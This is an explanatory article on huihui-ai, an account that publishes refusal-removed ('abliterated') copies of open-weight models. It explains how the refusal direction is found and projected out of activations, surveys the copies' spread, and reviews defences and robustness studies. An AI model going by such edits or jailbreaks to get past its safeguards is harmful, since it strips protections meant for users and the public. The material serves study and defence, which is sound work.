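# huihui-ai and its refusal-removed copies of open-weight AI models

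## How refusal can be removed from an open-weight model

huihui-ai is an account on Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing AI models, that publishes altered copies of other developers' language models. The originals decline requests that they treat as harmful, and huihui-ai edits that behaviour out. The account drew attention through volume: 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a security company's survey of such copies, gives a count of 192 models from huihui-ai alone, which other accounts had converted and reposted about 1,800 times by March 2026.

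### Weights and refusal training

A language model generates text by calculating with its weights, which are numbers set during training. Most current models have billions of them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights as files that anyone can download, run and alter.

Training usually has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and whatever the text contains about poisons or computer viruses. After this stage, the model continues any text it receives and has no consistent tendency to refuse. The second stage, fine-tuning, turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on sample requests paired with good answers, and often on human preferences as well. People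 compare answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal, typically an apology and a statement that the model cannot help.

This kind of refusal is part of the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. A company that runs a model as a service can add other safeguards, such as a filter that checks each request and answer. Those safeguards don't come with the download, and whoever runs the copy decides whether to add others.

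A developer also cannot recall a downloaded copy. If a company finds a fault in a model that it hosts, it can correct the model on its own machines for every user. A downloaded copy sits on someone else's disk and runs without contacting the developer. It stays the same when the developer posts a safer version, and its owner doesn't have to switch. Deleting the original page only stops new downloads from that page. 10a Labs makes the same point about altered copies, which persist on other accounts, in other file formats and on other sites even if the page they came from is deleted.

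### The refusal direction

The idea behind the edit comes from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues first described it in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post on the Alignment Forum on 27 April 2024. They presented the full work later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

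The researchers first looked for the particular components that produce a refusal, but found only a rough outline. They then asked more broadly whether many different harmful requests might all produce one common signal inside the model, and whether refusal depends on that signal. If so, erasing the signal should stop the model from refusing, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

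The researchers looked for such a signal by comparing activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text at one point inside a model while it runs. Like map coordinates, each list marks a position in a space, but this space has thousands of dimensions. The researchers ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations within each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single request, so the result, called the refusal direction, points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one.

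An arrow obtained in this way represents only a difference between two groups, and that difference may accompany refusal without causing it. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran the two tests on 13 chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters.

In the removal test, Arditi and colleagues erased the direction from the model's activations while it processed harmful requests. For the April post, they used 100 requests in ten categories, including fraud, disinformation and physical harm. They searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and had a separate model classify it as safe or unsafe. The second check was needed because a model might stop using those phrases and still produce nothing harmful. Refusals fell sharply and unsafe answers became common.

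In the other test, they added the direction while the models processed 128 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse. Google's Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". It also declined to answer a question about the use of games in education. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the direction plays a causal role in these models' refusals, since removing it largely stopped them and adding it led the models to refuse harmless requests.

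The arithmetic of removal is short enough to do by hand. Call the refusal direction r and give it length 1. For an activation x, the product x·r (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) measures how far x extends along r. The part of x that lies along r is then (x·r)r, and subtracting it leaves

x − (x·r)r.

In two dimensions, for example, suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0). Then x·r = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so the part of x along r is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it from x gives (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r because 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0.

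A second activation, (6.2, 1.6), differs from x only in extending 5 units along r instead of 3. The subtraction turns it into (3.2, −2.4) as well, so later steps in the calculation give the same result for both. If the difference between them was what triggered a refusal, it can no longer do so. The subtraction does not change an activation at right angles to r, such as (4, −3). In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the space lies at right angles to any one direction, which gives some idea of how a model can lose one behaviour and keep the rest.

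Arditi and colleagues also showed that an equivalent change to the weights makes the removal permanent, so it applies whenever anyone runs the altered model.

Arditi and colleagues found that the edit hardly changed the models' scores on standard tests of general knowledge, school science and arithmetic word problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and on which the altered models did worse. This is not very surprising, because some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to decline.

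The scores for one of huihui-ai's early models show changes of similar size but in a different pattern. Featherless, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, gives them in its listing *huihui-ai/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024). The original is a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The altered copy scored lower than the original on a hard test of general knowledge (41.71, down from 43.12) and on a collection of reasoning tasks (52.77, down from 53.92), but higher on TruthfulQA (64.92, up from 62.46). With one model and no margins of error, a change of a point or two means little, but the rise does suggest that the edit does not always reduce truthfulness.

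Arditi and colleagues (2024) did not claim to know what their direction represents. It might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that has a name. They also could not explain how a model computes it from the words of a request, or promise that later models would have one. Later research found that refusal involves more than a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, though adding any of them raised refusals in nearly the same way. When they removed the safety direction, models still declined many requests that were incomplete or beyond their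 abilities. Removing one direction can therefore stop much of a model's refusal, but not all of it. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, describes the evidence on the single-direction account as mixed.

### Refusal is separate from knowledge

Abliteration stops a model from refusing requests but adds no knowledge. The original model learned everything the abliterated copy can tell a user about a dangerous subject in the first stage of training, and would have given the same information if its refusal had been bypassed.

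There is some direct evidence that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different points in the text the model processes. Under some attacks, the model stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful.

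A model that stops refusing may still answer badly. Young reviews an experiment in which removing a single direction raised a model's rate of compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, altered programming models agreed to plant vulnerabilities in code, but how often they succeeded depended on the size of the model. A fall in refusals is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a model could help someone do. Judging that requires knowing how capable the original was, because abliteration does not make a weak model strong.

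People often confuse abliteration, which permanently edits a model's weights, with other ways around a safeguard, such as jailbreak prompts. A jailbreak prompt is wording that gets a model to answer a request it would normally decline, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. It doesn't change the weights, so the user has to supply it each time. It can also work on models that never leave a company's servers, though the company may notice and block it. Some jailbreaks append a string of odd-looking characters to a request, and Arditi and colleagues found that such strings work partly by suppressing the refusal direction, which abliteration removes from the weights.

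Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the weights by training the model further on requests it used to refuse, each paired with an answer that complies, until it learns to comply. This way of undoing safety training was known before 2024. Because the model learns from whatever the examples contain, it may also pick up new information or a different writing style. Abliteration doesn't train the model on examples. 10a Labs counts both methods as "uncensoring", along with merging an already altered model into another one, which is reasonable for a survey of supply but obscures this difference.

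In machine unlearning, researchers try to make a model lose particular facts or abilities, so that it can offer little on a subject even when it doesn't refuse. Abliteration is close to the reverse, because it removes the refusal and leaves the knowledge in place. A developer who had succeeded in keeping dangerous material out of a model would have less to fear from abliteration, which can't put that material back.

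### The word "abliteration"

Within days of the April post, a developer who goes by FailSpy was publishing models altered by its method and labelling them "abliterated". Featherless' *failspy/kappa-3-phi-abliterated* (2024), the listing for a modified version of Microsoft's small model Phi-3, is dated 6 May 2024, nine days after the post and more than a month before the research paper.

FailSpy explained the word "abliterated" in the model card (the description that accompanies a published model) for a later version of Meta's Llama 3. Another user's repackaged copy, *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, reproduces the card. The word combines "obliterated" with "ablate", from "ablation", the researchers' term for removing part of a system to see what it did. FailSpy chose it partly as a joke and partly to distinguish the model from the many "uncensored" ones already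 made by fine-tuning, since the aim was to keep as much as possible of the original model's knowledge and training. FailSpy described the result as "uncensored in the purest form I can manage".

The early claims were fairly modest. FailSpy, in *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, credited the method to the April post, warned that the model might still refuse or lecture the user about ethics, and admitted to limited testing. Others soon borrowed the technique. Hartford, Atkins and colleagues, in *Dolphin 2.9.2 Phi 3 Medium (Abliterated)*, had fine-tuned another Microsoft model to be more compliant, but found that some refusals survived because Microsoft had released only a version that already had safety training. The edit was then used to remove the remaining refusals, and their card includes the credit "Uncensored by FailSpy".

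huihui-ai was publishing abliterated models by September 2024. In its early model cards the account thanks FailSpy "for the original code and technique". In later ones huihui-ai drops the thanks and calls its work "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation to remove refusals", a sentence that recurs from one model to the next. The card for an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B has it too, right before a line in which huihui-ai reports using "a new and faster method". By then the word itself had loosened. Young applies "abliteration" to a whole family of edits, including one that does without a refusal direction altogether, so the label on a model identifies the behaviour that its maker set out to remove and leaves the exact procedure open.

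## What huihui-ai has published and how far it has spread

### The catalogue

huihui-ai publishes its models in two places. The full weights go on Hugging Face, and compressed versions go on Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer that has its own online registry. In about mid-April 2026, huihui-ai's Ollama catalogue had 97 entries, many of them offering several sizes of one model. The originals came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, IBM, LG and many smaller developers. The smallest was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, and the largest was a version of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion. Most were general chat models, but some were for reading images, translating or programming.

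According to 10a Labs, Chinese models make up 61% of the account's originals up to March 2026, compared with 38% of all repositories (model pages) in its survey. Two other large producers (accounts that publish models with refusal removed) drew mostly on Western models. 10a Labs thinks producers in general choose Alibaba's Qwen models because so many people already use them, and sees no specific shift towards Chinese models.

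Some entries in the catalogue are not abliterated models. huihui-ai has also merged models, cut down very large ones, and reposted a few without removing anything. Its descriptions of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder, which each have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, include the note "This is not the ablation version".

In a project called CensorTune, huihui-ai also trained models to refuse more. It fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on 622 harmful instructions and reports a "zero-pass rate" on 320 instructions, meaning the models rejected all of them. A model that refused every request would score just as well, so this result doesn't show whether the CensorTune models remained useful. They had 193 pulls (downloads counted by Ollama) by mid-April 2026, compared with 39,400 for the abliterated Qwen2.5 models.

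The account also seems to take requests. Around the start of 2025, visitors to huihui-ai's Hugging Face page asked for versions of LG's EXAONE and of SmallThinker, a small reasoning model. The page shows that huihui-ai updated an abliterated SmallThinker about a day after the request. EXAONE later appeared in the Ollama catalogue and became one of its more popular entries, with 44,100 pulls. Other visitors complained, one that an altered Llama model was broken and another that a model still wouldn't explain how to make a bomb.

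Some models needed a second attempt. Featherless' *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v2* (2024) is dated only three days after the first version. The new version scored higher than both the first version and Alibaba's original on an instruction-following test. A later revision, in Featherless' *Huihui-Qwen3-8B-abliterated-v2* (2025), fixed a fault that had produced garbled text.

### Warnings, tests and donations

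Visitors have to log in to Hugging Face, agree to share contact information and accept six warnings before they can download huihui-ai's *Qwen3-14B-abliterated*. In the warnings, huihui-ai states that it has "significantly reduced" the model's safety filtering, recommends the model for research, testing or controlled environments, and advises people to monitor its output. It also tells users that they are "solely responsible for any consequences" and that huihui.ai "bears no responsibility". The same warnings appear on some of its Ollama pages, including the page for *gpt-oss-abliterated*, an altered version of OpenAI's open-weight models.

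The access gate is a weak barrier. On the same page, huihui-ai points visitors to an Ollama version of the model. Sokhansanj (2025) also notes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a survey of altered models on Hugging Face, that third parties can repost a model there without requiring the login that the original host does.

The page for the Qwen3 model also includes huihui-ai's own test of how well the edit worked. The account gave each model 320 harmful instructions and counted a pass whenever the answer didn't trigger its check for refusals. Alibaba's original passed 246 times (76.88%) and the altered copy all 320 times. The altered copy's whole run took 2 minutes and 23 seconds, according to its log, or under half a second per instruction. That is enough time for the opening words of an answer, so the test could easily miss a refusal that came later, and the original may have declined more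 than the 74 requests counted. huihui-ai calls the test "only a simple judgment" and notes that a final result would need longer answers.

Below the test, huihui-ai asks for donations in bitcoin, writing that "a cup of coffee can do it". The same request appears across the account's pages, including the one for an older model, *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B abliterated*.

### How quickly the copies appear

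huihui-ai has a reputation for altering new models within days. Checking this requires two dates for each model. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models of that name, keeps a dated list of its recent releases, and Featherless gives a publication date for each huihui-ai model that it offers. Together they cover two models, through Featherless' *Huihui-Qwen3.6-27B-abliterated* (2026) and Featherless' *Huihui-Qwen3.8-27B-abliterated* (2026). A third case, Featherless' *DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B-abliterated* (2025), is slightly less exact, because the date of the original comes from the "0528" in its name.

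| Original model | Date of original | Date of huihui-ai's copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 28 May 2025 (from its name) | 30 May 2025 | 2 days |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 1 day |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | 16 August 2026 | 2 days |

"Rapid" describes these three fairly, but they are all small or mid-sized models from well-known developers. huihui-ai took longer with others. It published its altered 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19 September 2024, according to Featherless' *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024). The smallest model in the same family followed 67 days later, on 25 November, according to Featherless' *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024).

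The Ollama catalogue also lacks abliterated versions of some of the largest models. Qwen released the first Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, on 16 February 2026 and seven smaller ones over the next two weeks. By mid-April, huihui-ai offered abliterated versions of the seven smaller models on Ollama but not of the largest. Its abliterated DeepSeek-R1 family stopped at 70 billion parameters, and Ollama listed the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, only under its original name.

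### Copies made by other accounts

Once huihui-ai has published a model, other accounts can convert it to run on ordinary computers and post the result within days. The revised Qwen2.5 model is dated 22 September 2024, and the file history of mradermacher's repackaged copy, *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v2-i1-GGUF*, begins on 24 September.

10a Labs measured how common such copying is. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored", including Chinese and Japanese equivalents, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had posted. They found 17,727 candidate repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, then used GPT-5 to sort them and discard the irrelevant ones, about 30%. Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 were original altered models, 8,164 were repackaged copies, and the rest were merged models and datasets.

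huihui-ai's 192 models were about 5.5% of the originals, but the roughly 1,800 copies of them were 22% of all the copies in the survey. That works out at 1,800 ÷ 192, or about 9.4 copies for each huihui-ai original, compared with an average of 8,164 ÷ 3,471, or about 2.4, across the whole survey. If huihui-ai's models and their copies are left out, the average for everyone else falls to about 1.9.

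Age probably explains part of this difference. By 10a Labs' figures, producers made more than 40% of the originals in the last four and a half months of the period, so those models had little time to attract copies, while huihui-ai had been publishing since 2024. The search may also have covered large accounts more completely than small ones, because the researchers examined the full output of the 15 prolific producers but relied on keywords for the rest. Still, age and search method alone can't easily explain such a large gap, which suggests that redistributors (accounts that repackage other people's models) were especially interested in huihui-ai's work.

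Redistributors can copy huihui-ai's models without any arrangement with it. 10a Labs found no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate, and only 24% of producers also repackage models. Three redistributors made 52% of all copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 with a partly automated system. It also takes requests from the public, in about 3,000 discussions so far. A popular model can therefore reach several accounts because users asked for it, with no further work by the person who altered it.

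The totals are uncertain because GPT-5 classified each repository once, no person checked a sample of its decisions, and 10a Labs didn't measure how often it was wrong. The survey also counts repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, so two compressed versions of the same model can count as two. But it misses any copies in private repositories or on other hosting sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

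10a Labs also looked for software that uses these models. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, it found 1,643 applications that included, recommended or defaulted to an altered model. Of these, 109 (about 7%) used huihui-ai's models, far fewer than the 499 that used Dolphin, an older family of models fine-tuned to comply. But the 109 had 4,264 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. That was roughly 37% of the stars for all the applications, and more than any other identified group's applications had.

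10a Labs takes this as a sign that more visible projects, particularly Chinese-language chat applications, favour huihui-ai's models. That is plausible, but a few very popular projects could produce the same total, and people can star an application without installing it or choosing the huihui-ai model in it. The company classified a quarter of all 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious. It doesn't give a separate figure for those using huihui-ai's models, so the share among them could be different.

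### Pulls and downloads

Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Pulls on Ollama are therefore a useful second measure of how far the models have spread.

Pulls were very unevenly distributed across huihui-ai's catalogue. In mid-April 2026, its 97 entries had about 1.8 million pulls in total, and the DeepSeek-R1 family alone had 672,800, or 37%. Most of that family consists of "distills", smaller models trained to imitate the full DeepSeek-R1. Twenty-six entries had fewer than 1,000 pulls each, including several of the largest models in the catalogue. The abliterated Kimi K2 had 609, and a version of GLM-4.6, with 357 billion parameters, had 424.

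The most likely reason is hardware. The default version of huihui-ai's *deepseek-r1-abliterated* takes up 5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and the version with 70 billion parameters takes up 43 gigabytes. At the same rate of compression, a model with a trillion parameters would need over 600 gigabytes. So the most capable models that huihui-ai has altered are the ones that the fewest people can run at home.

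By June 2026, the pull count on huihui-ai's *deepseek-r1-abliterated* page had risen only slightly, to 699,400. The counts on its *qwen3.5-abliterated*, *Qwen3.6-abliterated* and gpt-oss pages, which cover newer model families, had grown much faster. The last column of the table gives Ollama's May 2026 pull counts for the unaltered models in its main library.

| Model family | huihui-ai, mid-April 2026 | huihui-ai, June 2026 | Unaltered models, May 2026 |
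|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 672,800 | 699,400 | 85 million |
| Qwen3.5 | 135,600 | 260,600 | 9.3 million |
| gpt-oss | 37,800 | 139,400 | 9.5 million |
| Qwen3.6 | not yet listed | 100,100 | 1 million |

For the first three families, huihui-ai's copies had about 1% to 3% as many pulls as the unaltered models. For Qwen3.6 the share was about 10%, but the real share was probably lower because the unaltered models had probably gained more pulls by June. huihui-ai wasn't the largest supplier of compliant models on Ollama. Dolphin 3 alone had 3.8 million pulls in May, about twice as many as huihui-ai's whole catalogue had a month earlier.

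One person can pull a model several times, and a program can do so thousands of times, so none of these numbers is a count of people. In Ollama's main library, dozens of old and mostly obscure models with very different purposes have between about 820,000 and 1 million pulls each. So many unrelated models are unlikely to have attracted nearly the same number of people. Automated systems that download the entire library would explain the pattern better, though Ollama doesn't say what caused it. The jump in pulls for huihui-ai's gpt-oss models is also hard to interpret. The count nearly quadrupled in about two months, although huihui-ai hadn't updated the models since the previous autumn.

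Pull counts can also understate use, because someone who pulls a model once can copy it to other machines or run it behind a chatbot that many people use.

Hugging Face's counts have similar problems. Sokhansanj points out that the site doesn't publish downloads per user, and that a person who runs a model on a new rented server each time may download it repeatedly. One of huihui-ai's older models, an altered Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, may be an example. In June 2026, Hugging Face showed 191,000 downloads and 51 likes for it, or about one like per 3,700 downloads. A newer huihui-ai model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, had about one like per 740 downloads. People can like a model long after downloading it, or never, so the comparison suggests repeated or automatic downloads but doesn't prove them.

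Download counts from huihui-ai's own pages can also understate how far its models have spread. The Qwen3-14B copy had 137 downloads in one month, when huihui-ai was already directing visitors to a newer version. Another account, QuantFactory, repackaged a huihui-ai model as *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B-abliterated-v2*, which had 59,210 downloads in one month in early 2025.

### More producers, and less need for any one of them

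huihui-ai is one of the larger accounts in a field where a few accounts get most of the attention. Sokhansanj collected 8,608 repositories of altered models from Hugging Face and found that the top 5% of providers had over 60% of the downloads. (10a Labs describes the 60% as a share of models, but the published article gives it as a share of downloads.) The search terms included "roleplay", so the collection probably contains some models whose makers weren't mainly trying to remove refusals.

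Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the altered models on unsafe requests. On average they complied with 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion, which is relevant to huihui-ai because its most popular models are mostly small.

Altered models were still rare on commercial services in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. People who wanted one generally had to download it from accounts such as huihui-ai.

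That changed somewhat in November 2025, when producers began using a new program that automated abliteration. Before then, 10a Labs writes, removing refusal required a working knowledge of how language models are built. Producers published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the program's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The program accounted for more than half of new originals in its first month and again in early 2026.

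The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055 over the same four and a half months. An average of about 92 new producers appeared each month, up from about 29 before. In the survey, 61% of all producers had released only one model, but one account used the program to alter models from 72 different families in 79 days.

With so many producers, an altered version of a new model is likely to appear even if huihui-ai doesn't make one. Huihui-ai altered Qwen3.8-27B within two days, and another producer used the automated program to make its own version, *Qwen3.8 27B absolute heresy*. Some of these producers also have larger audiences than huihui-ai. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed 25,800 downloads for huihui-ai's Gemma 4 model, which the account had updated a week earlier, and 437,000 for another producer's altered Gemma 4 model from April.

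## Whether safeguards inside downloadable models can last

Altered copies of popular models now appear within days of release, so the safety of an open-weight model depends on what protection remains after someone edits it. Some researchers think refusal training will only stop casual misuse. Others are trying to build refusal that survives editing, and a third group argues that lasting protection requires keeping harmful knowledge out of the model during training.

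### Refusal as a barrier to casual misuse

Much of the evidence for doubting that these safeguards can last comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on harmful examples. One was an open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters. The others, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, run on company servers, but customers could fine-tune them.

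Before this training, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a test of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were. Afterwards, all four scored over 80%. The researchers also looked for kinds of request where the safeguards still held and found none. The DeepSeek model answered even the most resistant request seven times across more than 30 versions of the attack.

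Murphy and colleagues describe the result as an "evil twin", a copy with all of the original's abilities and none of its limits. They argue that a defender has to close every gap because an attacker needs only one, and that nobody can recall a model after its release. A developer should therefore test a model both before and after adding refusal training, and assume that it will help with any request as well as it can. On this view, refusal still affects people who run the original model and don't try to get around its refusals, but it shouldn't count for much in deciding whether to release the weights.

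The researchers say a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attack on the three company-run models, but a developer can't impose one on a downloaded copy.

FAR.AI's later work supports the same conclusion. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), the full paper on these experiments, reports that as few as 10 harmful examples can almost entirely remove a model's safeguards. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI found that one fixed piece of text, reused across many requests, could get harmful answers from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro without any change to its weights.

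These results are strong evidence about the safeguards developers have shipped, but they don't prove that better ones are impossible. Murphy and colleagues suggest trying to build models that stop working when someone retrains them.

### Building refusal to survive editing

Abliteration works because much of a model's refusal depends on an easily found signal, the refusal direction. Several groups have tried to hide this signal or make refusal depend on more than it alone.

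In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) suppress the signal during training. Ordinary safety training leaves the signal in place, so a model can rely on it completely. Training the model to refuse harmful requests without the signal pushes it to find other grounds for refusal. The method made three popular models more robust against many kinds of attack, and took much less computation than earlier training of this kind. On Llama-3-8B, according to Young, it cut the success rate of attacks that remove the signal from 53% to 10%. Young also describes a related method that removes the signal at random during training, so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal, and reports that it cut attack success by about 95%.

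Another approach changes how the model refuses. Standard refusals are short and very similar, which makes their common signal easy to isolate. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes training on longer refusals, in which the model gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and briefly explains the ethical reason. Of the 10,000 training examples, 5,711 were ordinary harmless requests, which help the model stay useful.

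Three small models trained in this way refused every harmful request in the test. After abliteration, Llama-2-7B still refused 92.7%, Qwen2.5-3B 90.9% and Qwen2.5-1.5B 96.7%. Abliteration reduced refusal in ordinary models by 70% to 80%, according to Young. It also made two of the three specially trained models somewhat worse. Llama's score on a general knowledge test, for example, fell from 46.4 to 41.8.

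Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to hide the refusal signal by editing the model's weights. Where the model would normally produce the activations that lead to a refusal, it instead produces small random ones, which Truong calls aliases. Truong also edits later parts of the model to respond to the aliases as they did to the original signal. The model should still refuse, but comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests should no longer reveal a clear direction to remove.

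The defence had mixed results. Truong measures refusal with a score, where higher means more refusal. After abliteration, Llama-3-8B scored 7.85 with the defence and 5.69 without it. The defence raised Gemma-2-9B's score far more, from −16.01 to −1.31, but it stayed negative, and Truong acknowledges that the attack partly succeeded. The defence also reduced Gemma's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 56.2% to 33.6%, while Llama lost only 1.4 points on the same test.

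Truong points out that the defence is useless if an attacker can get the undefended weights and alter those instead. The same applies to any defence that a developer adds after a model's release. None of this work can protect the models that huihui-ai has already altered, because their original weights are public.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether a model's safeguards hold up better if they are built in during the first stage of training. They used several versions of a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model. One learned only from text that a classifier rated safe. Others also learned from unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, tags marking harmful material, examples of refusals, or all three.

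The version with all the ingredients refused most harmful requests both before and after abliteration. The versions with only filtered text, or with filtered and rewritten text, refused fewer after abliteration. Agnihotri and colleagues think the combination spreads safety cues more widely through the model, which makes them harder to remove with a single edit. The results fit that explanation, but the test used only 50 harmful requests per model, and models of this size are far less capable than the ones most people download.

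A model that resists one edit may still be vulnerable to others. The study's edit removed none of a Qwen3 model's refusals, but huihui-ai's altered Qwen3-14B showed no refusals in the account's own, cruder test. The two tests aren't directly comparable.

Young reviews two further defences, both based on deception. One plants decoy directions, so that an attacker who looks for the refusal direction finds the wrong one. It cut the success rate of an attack on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. The other trains the model to give mostly false answers to hazardous requests once an attacker has removed its refusal.

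The strongest evidence against relying on any one of these defences comes from a test of an older kind of defence, designed to stop people from fine-tuning a model on harmful examples. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two simple attacks that involve no further training, including abliteration. On three sets of harmful requests, success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Young reports that when an attacker abliterating Llama-3.1-8B could try many variants and keep the best, the attack succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against defended models and 99% of the time against a model with no defence.

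Kuo and colleagues attribute the failure to the designers' assumption that a model would learn harmful behaviour during fine-tuning. The defences tried to block that learning, but the model already had much of the relevant knowledge, and an attacker only needed to make it answer. Their result doesn't refute the defences built specifically against abliteration, but it suggests that a defence against one kind of attack may do little against another, so someone who can't abliterate a model may still be able to fine-tune it.

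### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If an altered model is dangerous because of the knowledge it contains, a developer could try to keep that knowledge out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models had little knowledge of the filtered subject and showed no loss of ability elsewhere.

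The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

Filtering has limits too. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a request, for instance through a search tool, so an attacker with the right documents could recover some of what the developer had left out. Developers also have to choose what to filter before an expensive training run, and they can't apply filtering to a model that already exists.

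Removing knowledge from a model also works better against some dangers than others. Detailed knowledge of pathogens is fairly specialised, so a developer can remove much of it without harming a general assistant. Fraud and harassment mostly require ordinary writing, and much malicious code draws on the same skills as legitimate programming, so removing those skills would leave a model of little use to anyone.

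In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, the filtered model lost refusals under abliteration. But they measured only whether models refused, not whether the answers contained anything dangerous. A model that knows nothing about a subject can comply with every request about it and still be harmless, so the result doesn't show that filtering fails.

### Whether newer models resist better

If developers were getting better at making refusal last, newer models should keep more of it after an edit. Young tested this with five pairs of older and newer open-weight models. Young applied several removal procedures to each model, then used an automatic judge to count how many of 972 harmful requests the model still refused. The table gives each original model's refusal rate and the range of rates after the main procedures.

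| Older and newer model | Older, original | Older, after removal | Newer, original | Newer, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% | 3.9–47.4% | 89.9% | 14.0–74.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% | 26.6–73.8% | 89.3% | 0.6–90.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2% | 3.6–33.5% | 84.1% | 10.8–68.3% |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7% | 3.7–32.8% | 73.6% | 4.0–28.5% |
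| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% | 4.7–52.6% | 88.5% | 18.0–73.8% |

The results varied by pair. The OLMo models showed the clearest sign of resistance. After one procedure, the older model had a refusal rate of 3.6% and the newer one 65.0%. The two Mistral Small models refused at almost the same rate after removal, even though the newer one had refused more before it. Gemma 4 refused as often as the original after one procedure and almost never after another.

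Chance had a large effect. When Young repeated the procedures on the smallest pair, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 points, and in one case by 25. The choice of requests also mattered. Under one group of procedures, the newer Gemma model kept about 49 points more refusal than the older one on requests for malicious code, but about 7 points less on the public test sets. Testing one pair with one procedure could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

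Young also tested eight altered copies that others had already published, three of them by huihui-ai. huihui-ai's copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the 972 requests, while the original refused 89.9%. Another account's copy of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7%, while the original refused 84.1%. Each copy's average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and programming was within one point of its original's.

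Both copies refused far less than any version Young made of the same models, because the study limited how much each procedure could search and how much it could disturb the model. The percentages in the table therefore show how much refusal survived a limited attempt, and a more determined person may leave much less. An almost fully compliant copy of Olmo 3.1 was already public, although Olmo 3.1 had looked like the best example of a newer model that resists removal.

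### What a refusal rate measures

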